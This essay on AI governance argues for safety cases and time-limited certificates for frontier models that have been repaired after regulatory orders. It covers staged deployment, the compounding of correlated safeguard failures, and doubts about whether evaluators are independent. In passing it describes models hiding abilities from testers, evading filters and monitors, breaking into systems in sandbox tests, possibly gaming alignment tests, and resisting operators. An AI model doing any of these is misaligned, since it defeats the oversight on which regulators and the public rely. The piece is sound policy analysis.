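A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Builders of aircraft and nuclear plants have long written them. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should not continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning without structured safety documents. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

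OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes different protections for each stage of a model's life: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use it, and safeguards against misuse once the public can. A model must be reviewed before it moves to the next stage. An agency could lift an order in the same stages, allowing a repaired model to be used first in the laboratory, then by staff, and finally by customers.

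A safety case is attractive to a certifier because it can combine several weak pieces of evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a dangerous ability survived the repair, a 10% chance that the filter would fail to block it, and a 10% chance that monitoring would miss the result. If these failures are independent, the chance that all three happen is 0.1%.

These failures probably aren't independent. A model able to hide an ability from testers may also be good at evading filters and monitors. If each later safeguard has a 50% chance of failing once the ability has survived, the combined risk is 2.5%, or 25 times as high. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic acknowledges the same problem when it says "somewhat likely". A certifier should ask the developer to show that each safeguard works against a model that has already got past the others. Testers could do that by testing the monitor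 on a version of the model with the ability restored.

A safety case also lets critics identify the claim they doubt and ask for the evidence behind it. Its main weakness is that the developer writes it and naturally looks for reasons to proceed. An agency could correct for that by paying a second team to write the case against release.

### A certificate with limits

A certificate for a repaired model could cover one version for a limited time, without guaranteeing that the capability is gone forever. In Britain a car's annual test certificate means only that the car met the standard on the day, and the owner has to renew it every year. The model's certificate might state that outside testers, with full access to that version and $500,000 to spend, failed in 300 attempts to make it break into any of 20 named systems, and that retraining within the same budget did not restore the skill. It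 could expire after six months, or as soon as the developer changed the weights, connected new tools or published the model.

Developers and evaluators already make roughly this kind of claim. In October 2025 Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, gave a bound on the risk of harmful autonomous action by two Claude models: "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic also extended the claim to future models, but only within a specified scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during a single month.

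Some renewal rules also exist. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed, under EU rules, to review the safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It must revise them if later training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations raise the risk. The FRONTIER Act, if Congress passed it, would require assessments of the largest developers just as often. An evaluator who decided that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid would have to report that decision within seven days.

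A limited certificate gives the developer a reason to attempt the repair. Without a standard for success, a company under an order might sensibly spend its money on lawyers instead, or on a replacement model that the order didn't cover. The certificate's conditions could also let officials return a model to hospitals and security teams while keeping it off the open market, which would be better than choosing between a permanent ban and an unconditional release.

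Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report good results on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. The same doubt applies to the newer Claude models' improvement in the sandbox test, from 39% to about 3%. Cotra also thinks it is hard to bound the risk with confidence even a few months ahead, so a six-month certificate looks optimistic.

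A certificate's value also depends on who signs it. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, isn't truly independent and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic's chief executive had compared evaluators inside AI companies to bank supervisors, but a bank, unlike an AI company, can't dismiss its supervisors.

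The FRONTIER Act would partly meet the strong complaint about authority by giving licensed evaluators a legal right to unredacted records. Independence is harder to resolve, because the bill would require evaluators to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and a strict reading might exclude METR, which has more experience of this work than almost anyone. The evaluator's responsible official would certify only that the report was accurate and complete, that the evaluator was qualified and free of conflicts, and that the work followed the rules. The public might wrongly take that signature as a guarantee that the model is safe.

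People outside the process are unlikely to read the caveats, and a premature assurance can mislead even those who do. According to Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic whose list of complaints is reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the company wrote to Congress that its models' break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". It later walked the letter back, and its chief executive accepted that it could have handled the matter better. A legislator who relied on the first letter would have concluded that better network settings would solve the problem.

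Despite these objections, a short certificate seems worth having for an ability such as hacking, where testers can name the targets and count successes, provided that officials never call it proof of removal. The case is much weaker for certifying that a model would never resist its operators, because Cotra's point about missing methods fully applies there. An agency could reasonably lift an order based on evidence from hacking tests. Where the concern is resistance, it should make any permission depend on an off switch that the model can't reach and that inspectors can test without trusting the model.
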